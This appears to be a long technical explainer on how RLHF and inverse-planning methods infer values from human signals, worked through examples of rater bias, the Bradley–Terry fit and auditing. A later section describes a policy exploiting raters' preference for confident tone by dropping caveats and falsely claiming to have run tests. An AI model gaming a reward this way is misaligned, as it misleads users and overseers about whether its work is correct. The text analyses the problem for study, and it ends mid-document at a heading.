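# Explicit models of the human overseer compared with black-box reward models

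## From human signals to values: the problem and the basic terms

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from human reactions. People pick the better of two answers, push a robot arm back on course, demonstrate a task or type a complaint, and engineers turn these reactions into training data. The person who reacts is the overseer, or the rater when they compare or score outputs. A signal is anything the overseer does that counts as evidence of values.

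People's signals can differ from their values. A tired rater sometimes clicks on the worse answer, and a rater who can't check a piece of code has to judge it by how it looks. So any method that learns from people has to assume something about how their signals relate to their values. In one family of methods, researchers write the assumption down as a model of the person, with goals, beliefs and errors as separate parts. In the other, engineers train a neural network to predict the signals and use its output as the measure of quality. The choice between them depends partly on how accurate each is, how much data each needs, and whether anyone outside the project can find the assumption and correct it when it's wrong.

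### Rewards, policies and RLHF

A reward function gives each outcome or answer a number for how good it is. A policy determines how likely a system is to take each action in a given situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to find a policy by trial and error. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, and over many rounds training makes the actions that earned reward more likely.

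For a thermostat, anyone can write the reward down in a line. Nobody knows how to do that for "a good answer to a programmer's question". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people, and the standard recipe has three steps. Engineers first train a language model to answer questions, mostly by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the learned reward model, to predict which answer people pick. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Many texts write β for the strength of that penalty. Here β always means the rationality parameter, which comes up shortly.)

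OpenAI established this recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and practice has changed a lot since. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one of several training stages, with a growing share of training using rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Training still relies on human preferences for much of what a program can't check, especially style, tone and other qualities that are hard to define.

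The assumption matters because the last step of RLHF trains the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to something the raters never wanted, the policy will produce more of it.

### From a choice back to a reward

A human model is the assumed probability of each signal, given the overseer's reward function, beliefs and limits. By far the most common one is the Boltzmann choice rule. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

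P(choose c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

With only two options, A and B, this simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The parameter β measures how consistently a rater's choices follow reward. Suppose β is 1 and answer A's reward is two points higher than answer B's. Then the probability that the rater picks A is σ(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 88%. With a one-point lead it is 73%, and with no lead it is 50%. If β is 0, the rater chooses at random, and if β is 3, the two-point lead gives 99.8%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that as β grows without limit, the rater picks only from the best options.

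The two-option form is the Bradley–Terry model, and most learned reward models are trained with it, usually with β fixed at 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 100 points to the scores of both answers leaves every predicted choice the same. A reward model's score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question.

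Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann rule for a person who settles for good enough, meaning that their choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Among all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule assumes the least beyond it (technically, it has maximum entropy), and a bigger shortfall means a lower β. This is a decent argument for using the rule when one knows nothing else about the person, but a much weaker argument that people really choose this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges that the rule has critics.

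*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes the rule as a model of failing to optimise the true reward. The rule does not by itself describe how a person learns. Its most important limitation for what follows is that it allows only for slips, which become rarer as the gap between the options widens. A rater who has been misled may reliably choose the wrong answer, and for what seems like a good reason.

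Given a human model, one can use Bayes' rule to infer rewards from choices. The prior is how plausible each candidate reward function was before the signal came in. The likelihood, which the human model supplies, is the probability of the signal if that candidate were the true one. The posterior is the updated plausibility, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Suppose a rater either values correct code two points more than broken code or places no value on correctness, and each candidate starts at 50%. The rater then picks the correct answer over the incorrect one. The likelihood of that choice is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.50 under the second, so the posterior for the first is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or about 64%. More choices of the correct answer would raise it further.

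The same reasoning applies to more than comparisons. Jeon and colleagues treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even when the options were never stated. A person who hits a robot's off switch could have let it carry on, so the robot's plan probably had a low reward. Shoes in a neat row by the door are also evidence of what people want, because someone took the trouble to line them up. But someone has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

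### Confidence or correctness?

Here is an invented case that is simple enough to compute with. A rater compares pairs of answers to coding questions. The answers can differ in whether the code is correct and in whether the accompanying text sounds confident or hesitant. There are two sets of comparisons:

| What the rater sees | How the answers differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test results shown | Only in correctness | The correct answer wins 88% of the time |
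| Test results hidden | Only in tone | The confident answer wins 73% of the time |

Does the rater value confidence, or mistake it for correctness?

With β = 1 again, the first result amounts to a two-point lead for correct code and the second to a one-point lead for a confident tone. The rater may simply value a confident tone half as much as working code. Or the rater may care only about working code and, without test results, treat tone as a clue to whether the code works. If the rater thinks a confident answer is 75% likely to be correct and a hesitant one 25% likely, the expected difference is half of two points, or one point, and the rule again gives 73%.

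The two explanations lead to different advice. A system that learns to sound confident is giving the rater what they want if they like confident answers. But if the rater is using tone as a clue, the system is learning to exploit a mistake. It sounds sure whether or not the code works, which makes the clue worthless, and a rater who found out would presumably object.

Nobody has run this exact experiment, but there is decent evidence that something like it happens. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. This seems to fit the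 explanation that raters make mistakes. But assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and the researchers could not tell which way the causation ran. Assertive answers may have been better, or good answers may have come across as assertive.

"Confident" may also be slightly the wrong word for what raters respond to. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) analysed, annotators marked down hedged phrases but showed no preference for emphatic ones. A reward model in the same study followed a similar pattern. Its scores averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. So it's safest to picture the confident answer in the example as one that states its solution plainly, and the hesitant answer as one that opens with "I'm not sure, but".

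Newer reward models still show the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard leaderboard. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when a hedge preceded them. When the hedge preceded the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. These are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the ones that leading labs use internally might do better.

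In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a comparison platform where users see both programs running before they vote, because people often misjudge code they can't run. Even then, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues from votes on the same platform, people's choices depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface design as well as correctness. Real pairs of answers differ in all these ways at once. The invented case changes only one feature at a time, and a developer is unlikely to have real comparisons that do the same.

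### The two families

Explicit human models come from robotics and cognitive science. A researcher writes down, part by part, how a person with given values would behave, and then asks which values best explain what the person did. In one well-known version, inverse planning, the researcher infers the goals and beliefs behind a course of action. *AutoToM* (2025) describes this as inverting a model of a rational agent. The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) is fairly typical. It has a prior over goals, a rule for how observations change beliefs, and a Boltzmann rule for how someone with those goals and beliefs picks an action. In the coding case, such a model would have a named parameter for how likely the rater thinks a confident answer is to be correct. One person could set it to 75%, another could object, and both would know which assumption they disagreed about.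 The drawback is that somebody has to think of including the parameter and then get it roughly right.

Language-model developers mostly use learned reward models. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single score. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to represent the question and answer. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 such numbers, none of them labelled. The model is called a "black box" because nobody can read the reasons for a score off the parts that produced it. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, counts poor interpretability among the main limitations of single-number rewards. The advantage is that engineers don't have to decide beforehand which features of an answer matter, since the network learns them from the comparisons. The training objective,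 the Bradley–Terry formula, is still a model of the human, but it has no term for what the rater believed. Trained on the coding comparisons, the network would tend to score confident answers higher, whichever explanation of the 73% was true.

The two families are more closely related than their separate literatures suggest. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, belongs to the first, and Lambert remarks that reward modelling has the same high-level problem statement, even though people often treat the two as unrelated fields. Some work falls between the families. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of coding answers on named features such as clarity and error handling, then fitted a simple regression to developers' choices. The result is a readable list of weights,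 which shows, for instance, that developers leaned towards shorter explanations in chat-based coding. But these weights show only which features were associated with being chosen. A large weight on confident tone, for example, would not explain why raters chose the answers that had it.

### What an audit has to answer

An auditor is someone outside the team that built a system who wants to know whether its reward reflects what people value. The auditor needs to examine the assumed link between human signals and values, and can ask three questions about it.

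In the coding case, an outsider can read the link between signal and values if they can find where the system turns "the rater chose the confident answer" into a conclusion about what the rater wants, and can state that conclusion in words.

The auditor should be able to test the link, so it should imply something about raters that could turn out to be false. If the model attributes the 73% to a belief that confident answers are usually correct, the auditor can ask raters how often they think such answers are correct, or collect new comparisons and see whether the predictions hold. This test is harder to pass than the usual accuracy check, because a model can predict choices very well and still be wrong about why people made them.

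Auditors should be able to change the model and see the effect. For example, an auditor who concludes that tone is only a clue should be able to remove the credit for tone without changing the credit for correctness, then see what happens to the scores and then to the policy.

Each of these can fail separately. An outsider may be able to read a human model with five labelled parameters in a minute without knowing whether any of them is true of real raters. Someone can run thousands of test answers through a black-box reward model and precisely measure a bias towards confident tone without locating the part of the network responsible. Auditing also depends on access to the data and how it was collected. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the coding case, an auditor might therefore be unable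 to find out whether the raters saw the test results.

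## How an explicit human model is built and inverted

An explicit human model is usually a short program that takes a goal and returns the probability of each possible action. To invert it, a researcher runs it for every candidate goal and compares how probable each goal makes the person's observed actions.

### Two goals in a corridor

Suppose a person is standing in an office corridor, with the kitchen at the left end and the printer at the right. A robot could help by fetching a mug or a pack of paper, if its software could work out where the person is going. Before the person moves, both goals are equally likely. A step toward the person's goal is worth two units more than a step away from it.

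With β = 1, the Boltzmann choice rule gives someone who wants the kitchen an 88% chance of stepping left, and someone who wants the printer a 12% chance. The person steps left. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the kitchen is

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second step left raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98. Each step left multiplies the odds on the kitchen by exp(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1. If β is 0.25, the factor is only about 1.6, and reaching 0.98 takes eight steps instead of two.

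The same two steps can support quite different conclusions under different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Kitchen after one step left | Kitchen after two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| β equally likely to be 1 or 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| β = 1, but the kitchen starts at 10% | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| β = 1, with a 20% chance that the person has the two ends mixed up | 0.73 | 0.79 |

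An auditor who thinks 98% is too high after two steps can trace the number to β = 1, change β to 0.25 and get 73%. Observing people in corridors could show whether they are as consistent as β = 1 assumes.

Noise averages out, so in the first four rows enough steps to the left bring the posterior arbitrarily close to 100%. But more steps can't rule out a mix-up, because a person who wants the printer and wrongly thinks it's on the left will also walk left the whole way. If there's a 20% chance of that mistake, no number of steps can take the posterior above 80%.

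### Candidate rewards and the prior

Most real tasks have far more than two candidate reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over all the reward functions a task could have, whereas earlier IRL had looked for a single best one. They argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one reward function. In their example, an expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three places, and a high reward at any of the three would explain this choice.

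The choice of prior depends on the task. A uniform prior treats every reward within some range as equally plausible. If most situations probably don't matter much to the person, a prior centred on zero makes more sense. For a task with a few clear goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. In their simulated adventure games, similar situations tend to have similar rewards (a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure). They recovered the rewards more accurately with a prior that included this pattern than with generic priors. Each prior amounts to a claim about what people want, which critics can dispute before anyone collects data.

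### The planner

The planner turns each candidate reward into predicted behaviour. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations (states) a person can be in, the actions open to them, the probability of each next state and the rewards. People do many things that have no immediate payoff, such as walking to a kitchen. So the planner computes a value for each action, written Q*, which is the reward now plus the discounted reward still to come if the person acts as well as possible afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir then use Q* where the simple choice rule has the reward:

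P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′, R)), where R is the candidate reward function and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in state s.

Multiplying these probabilities over everything the expert did gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. This is safe only if the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than still experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout.

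Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that were good but imperfect. The inferred rewards and the resulting policies were closer to the truth than those from an earlier IRL algorithm. But because the experts were programs, the test can't show whether the planner resembles a person.

Psychologists have come closer to testing that. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, asked whether people interpret each other's behaviour by inverting a planner. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through small mazes with three labelled goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. The planner charged a cost for every step until the dot reached its goal. The researchers tried several versions of it, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed:

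| Assumption about the dot's goal | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 |
| No planning: the goal is whatever the latest move points towards | 0.96 |

The crude rule in the last row did almost as well as the best planner, so most of the scenes couldn't distinguish inverse planning from a much simpler method. The exceptions were mainly scenes where the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it. A dot heading for goal B would have gone through the gap, so people took the detour as evidence against B even when the latest move pointed equally towards A and B. The inverse planner matched their judgments because it uses the whole path, while the crude rule failed because it uses only the last move. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and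 then judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the version with changeable goals stayed at 0.95.

The fitted values of β may be the most useful result for an auditor. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, and the version with changeable goals with β at 2. The fixed-goal version can't represent a change of mind, so it can treat a detour only as noise, which lowers β. A low fitted β can therefore mean either that people are erratic or that the researcher's list of possible goals was too short.

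### Adding human limits

So far the planner's only flaw is random slips. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, add other flaws by altering one part of the planning calculation at a time. The calculation is known as the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is what the best available action would bring on average, counting both the next reward r and the value of the state s′ where the person ends up. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Changing each part produces a recognisable human limit:

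| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Use an average weighted towards better actions, with β setting the weights | Noisy choices |
| Probabilities P | Inflate the chance of good outcomes | Optimism |
| Probabilities P | Inflate the chance of the likeliest outcome | Illusion of control |
| Reward r | Count losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
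| Adding up rewards | Keep only the most intense moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it | Short-sightedness |

Each change has a number that sets its strength, and a researcher who doesn't know the number can infer it together with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. It modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person would rather take $100 now. The preference flips when both sums are 30 days further away, because $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes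 their mind when the day comes.

People also differ in whether they expect this. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she reaches the shop. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

The program that models a person has separate inputs for what the person values, which shops they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptation and how noisy their choices are. Evans and colleagues gave each continuous input a grid of values and computed the posterior for every combination. In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. The posterior probability that this person preferred the café was 0.59. When the researchers left temptation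 out of the model, the same method inferred that the person probably preferred the doughnut shop, and the café trip could be explained only as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error was seven points, which includes an even split. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. Because the diner is fictional, agreement with human judges is the only available standard, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority.

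The evidence that the program uses the right kinds of inputs is better. When participants explained a route in their own words, most of what they wrote corresponded to one of those inputs. For example, some suggested that the person didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, and others that the temptation was too strong. An auditor with no training in statistics could argue about either explanation.

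### Signals other than actions

People who oversee AI systems mostly give feedback as comparisons, corrections and comments. Jeon and colleagues' framework of reward-rational choice treats these signals as choices. To apply it, the researcher has to list the options for each type of signal and add a grounding function, which maps each option to something the reward function can score. For example, a robot's reward function can score a path across a room but not the press of a switch, so the grounding function has to map the press to a path.

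| Signal | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | The path itself |
| Push on the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
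| Instruction | Every instruction they could have given | All the paths that comply, each equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | One or the other | The path the robot took (praise), or the path the person had expected (punishment) |

Once these two pieces are in place, the Boltzmann rule supplies the likelihood and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

The alternatives a person could have chosen matter most when interpreting instructions. Someone who wanted a robot to stay still would probably have asked for that instead of saying "Do not go into the water". Because the likelihood compares the instruction with others the person could have given, standing still becomes a poor guess at what they meant, even though it complies perfectly. The model of praise and punishment relies on experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations. Mild punishment after a decent performance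 may therefore only mean that the person expected more.

An explicit human model can list the wrong options for the person's choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A model that lists both packets as options will treat the purchase as evidence that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The list is explicit, though, so anyone can read it and object to it.

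To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods, each with its own β. This makes the strong assumption that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. If the person in the corridor has the two ends mixed up, walks left and then waves the robot to the left, the model would count the two actions as separate evidence even though both come from the same mistake.

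The framework can also help a system decide what to ask for next, by calculating which type of signal would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

### Acting under the remaining uncertainty

Once the system has a posterior over rewards, it has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior-weighted average of the reward functions. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its expected value under the posterior equals its value under the average rewards.

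In the corridor example, the value of β determines whether the robot should consult the person. Suppose fetching the right item is worth 2, fetching the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first is worth 1.6 after subtracting a penalty for the interruption. After one step left with β = 1, fetching a mug is worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average, so the robot should fetch it. With β = 0.25, fetching the mug is worth only 1.24, so the robot should ask. A second step raises that value to 1.46, but the robot should still ask.

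The theorem has two limits that matter for safety. It concerns the average loss, so it gives no special protection against an unlikely disaster unless some candidate reward function penalises that disaster heavily. It also treats the posterior as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of acting cautiously now to learn more later. In the corridor example, asking had to be added by hand as an extra action with its own value.

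### Inferring the limits instead of the values

Sometimes the values are easier to specify than the mistakes. In medical diagnosis, for example, a researcher can often state roughly what a correct or incorrect diagnosis is worth, and wants to know how doctors fall short. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the researcher choose which parts of the model to fix and which to infer. In their main example, they fix the reward and infer the doctor's flexibility, optimism and adaptivity. Flexibility is how freely the doctor departs from a default way of acting to get better results. Optimism is how far the doctor's picture of the world is skewed towards good outcomes, and adaptivity is how readily their beliefs change in response to surprising evidence.

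The simulated doctors order tests that are right 70% of the time. Each test costs 1 unit, a correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. One doctor is too optimistic and overreacts to each result. Another reads the results correctly but settles for too little evidence. Both tend to diagnose disease after two positive tests, but an unbiased doctor would wait for a third.

Standard Bayesian IRL, which assumed that both doctors were rational, attributed the haste to their values. It estimated that the first doctor treated an error as 2.70 times as important as a success and the second as 2.60 times, when the true figure was 3.60. The margins of error were about 0.3 on each estimate, so the two doctors were indistinguishable. Jarrett and colleagues' method told them apart, but it was given the true reward. If the reward had also been unknown, there would have been a third possible explanation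 for the haste, that the doctor minds errors less.

Jarrett and colleagues also fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, to describe when doctors ordered brain scans. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the fitted optimism was about 0.26 for all patients together, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for those with a genetic risk factor. The researchers present these numbers as an "as-if" reading of behaviour and make no claim about what doctors actually think. That seems right, since the records contain decisions and test results but not the doctors' beliefs.

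### What the inference costs

Exact inference requires a separate run of the planner for every candidate. This was feasible in Chan and colleagues' simplest experiments because the reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, which makes 4³ = 64 candidates. Ten unknown numbers would give about a million candidates, which would take about 17 minutes at one millisecond per run. Twenty would give about a trillion and take 35 years. Unknown beliefs and biases multiply the total further. For example, adding three limits with ten possible strengths each makes the computation a thousand times longer.

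The difficulty of inference is a large part of why so much of the literature uses mazes and tiny grids. Freedman and colleagues give tractable inference as a reason for their toy environments, and Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as a computationally demanding search through a space of reward functions that is typically infinite. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about five more unknowns with four possible values each.

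Goals that people express in words are even harder. A manager might want software that new staff can understand without help. Someone has to think of this goal before a computer can work out its likelihood, because it isn't a point on any grid. Newer systems such as CLIPS pair inverse planning with language models, and in some of them the language model suggests a short list of candidate goals. Any goal missing from that list has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the person does.

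Another way to save time is to sample reward functions, which Ramachandran and Amir do with a random walk. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current candidate. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over time, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited candidates approximates the average reward function under the posterior. The algorithm also keeps the best policy for the current candidate. A small change in the reward often leaves that policy optimal, and a few updates are usually enough when it doesn't, so the algorithm rarely has to plan from scratch.

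For a uniform prior, the number of steps provably grows only with the square of the number of states. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the task. A task that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million. The proof also requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows, which, if β stays fixed, has the same effect as assuming a noisier expert.

Many researchers look for the one reward function that makes the data most likely instead of computing the full posterior. Jeon and colleagues note that in more recent work this function is often a neural network. Finding a single best fit takes far less computation, but it does not show how plausible the alternatives were. In the corridor, the best fit after one step left would be "kitchen" whether β was 1 or 0.25.

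## The human model hidden inside a learned reward model

Engineers who train a learned reward model also accept a single best fit, but they use no planner or list of candidate goals. Their model of the human is the Bradley–Terry formula they use to train the network, which relies on strong assumptions about raters.

### How the network learns to score answers

For each comparison, the reward model gives both answers a score, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce this loss:

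loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it's two points behind. The size of each adjustment depends on the probability the network gave to the answer the rater rejected. A pair the network has wrong by two points therefore causes an adjustment about seven times as large as a pair it has right by two points.

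For the last step of RLHF, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the policy that best balances high scores against the penalty for drifting:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

With λ = 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small error in the scores can cause a large change in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

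Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solve the formula above for r and substitute the result into the same loss, so the language model learns directly from the comparisons. DPO saves a lot of engineering but keeps the same assumptions about raters.

### The formula as a claim about raters

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the training loss as maximum likelihood for a binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from what they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the probability of a recorded choice is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum, which is the training loss. The network with the lowest loss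 is therefore the one that would make the raters' choices most probable if raters behaved as the formula assumes.

So the black box in RLHF is the reward. The human model is explicit, and it fits on one line, but developers rarely present it as a claim about people or test it as one. It makes at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it sits in the formula | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
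| All choices are equally consistent | β is 1 for every rater and every question | A rater who reads short programs carefully and guesses on long ones |
| Judgments are independent | The probabilities multiply | A rater who brings the same misconception to 500 pairs |
| There is a single scale of value | Each answer gets one number | A group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Raters know what they are judging | r depends on the answer, whatever the rater could see of it | A rater who never saw the test results |

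A group can break the third assumption even if each member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show why no reward model can fit them. Each win rate requires a lead of 0.69 points, so the three leads add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three scores must add up to zero around the loop. A more capable network doesn't help, because it can expose more of these loops by telling more answers apart.

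Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding questions. The assumption is therefore false, but it barely worsens predictions of votes on whole chatbots: the best single scale lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a coin flip carries one bit. Xing also warns that mixing different questions and voters can by itself create loops.

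The assumption of equal consistency can do more damage. In another of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last, and most raters get every pair right:

| Pair | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

A reward model trained equally on the three pairs ranks B first. This could happen if B and C were the same program except for an obvious bug in C, while A solved the problem in an unfamiliar way that raters found hard to judge. The formula has no term for how hard a comparison is to judge, so it treats A's narrow wins as evidence that A is only slightly better.

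A general result from Halpern and colleagues explains the reversal. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, a method known in voting theory as the Borda rule. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. Without C, A would rank first. With a second, nearly identical copy of C, B's average would rise to 72% and A's would stay at 60%. The ranking of the two good answers therefore depends on how many bad ones the developers sampled.

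### When a rater's mistake becomes a value

A network trained on both sets of comparisons in the coding example can fit them exactly by giving two points for correct code and one for a confident tone. A wrong, confident answer then scores 1 and a correct, hesitant one scores 2, so the correct answer still ranks higher.

But the policy can use tones outside the range the raters saw. We can call the difference between the hesitant and confident answers one unit of confidence. The policy could add more by dropping every caveat, calling the solution standard practice and saying that it has run the tests. If the network's score keeps rising linearly with confidence, a wrong answer with three units of confidence scores 3 and beats a plain correct answer, which scores 2. If the policy originally gave the plain correct answer nine times as often as the wrong one, then with λ = 0.5 the wrong answer's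 share of these two answers would rise from 10% to 45%.

Real networks don't have to extrapolate linearly, so the exact figure means little, but the direction is plausible. *BiasReducer*, a September 2026 paper on correcting such biases, describes reward models that favour long or confident answers, which leads language models to write answers that score higher but are no more correct.

If the raters were only using tone as a clue, the network has recorded their mistake as a value, and nothing in the fit gives the mistake away. Xing shows that when a habit of judgment adds a consistent bonus b to each answer, on top of the reward R* that raters would endorse after looking at everything relevant, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly with

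r = βR* + b.

Here R* is two points for correctness and b is one point for confidence. More comparisons of the same kind would only estimate their sum more precisely. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, would also be high, because the raters make the same mistake in those comparisons. The network's inputs don't include the fact that would make an auditor suspicious, which is that the raters of tone couldn't see the test results.

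A related problem arises when raters miss a difference. Suppose one program has a security hole that raters can't spot. They split evenly between that program and a safe one, so the network gives both the same score, as it would if they were equally good. If raters occasionally notice the hole, enough comparisons will reveal a preference, but Xing's lower bound on the number required grows with 1/β². Raters who are a tenth as sensitive to a difference need to supply about a hundred times as many comparisons.

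### What a two-point lead means

In the formula, β only multiplies the reward. Raters with β = 1 and reward differences of 2 and 1 therefore choose with the same probabilities as raters with β = 0.5 and reward differences of 4 and 2. So comparisons can't distinguish careful raters who see a small difference in value from careless raters who see a large one.

Fixing the scale gives a unique answer. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring the weights on different qualities to add up to one. In the coding example, this gives weights of two thirds for correctness and one third for confidence, with β = 3. The rise in β from 1 to 3 reflects only the new unit of measurement, not more consistent raters. An auditor can interpret the two-to-one ratio of the weights, but not either weight on its own.

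*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) relaxes the assumption of one β for everyone. It estimates a separate β for each crowdworker together with the rewards, and allows negative values for workers who tend to pick the worse item. This method also has to fix the overall scale first. After that, the data can show that one worker is twice as consistent as another, but still not how consistent either is in absolute terms. (Some newer methods let β vary from one judgment to the next; a later section covers them.)

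The scale of the scores matters once engineers train a policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ. Comparisons from careless raters produce scores that are closer together, so with the same λ the policy will move less towards what the raters want. Engineers can correct for this by adjusting λ, but they can't work out the right value from the comparisons.

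### Raters who disagree

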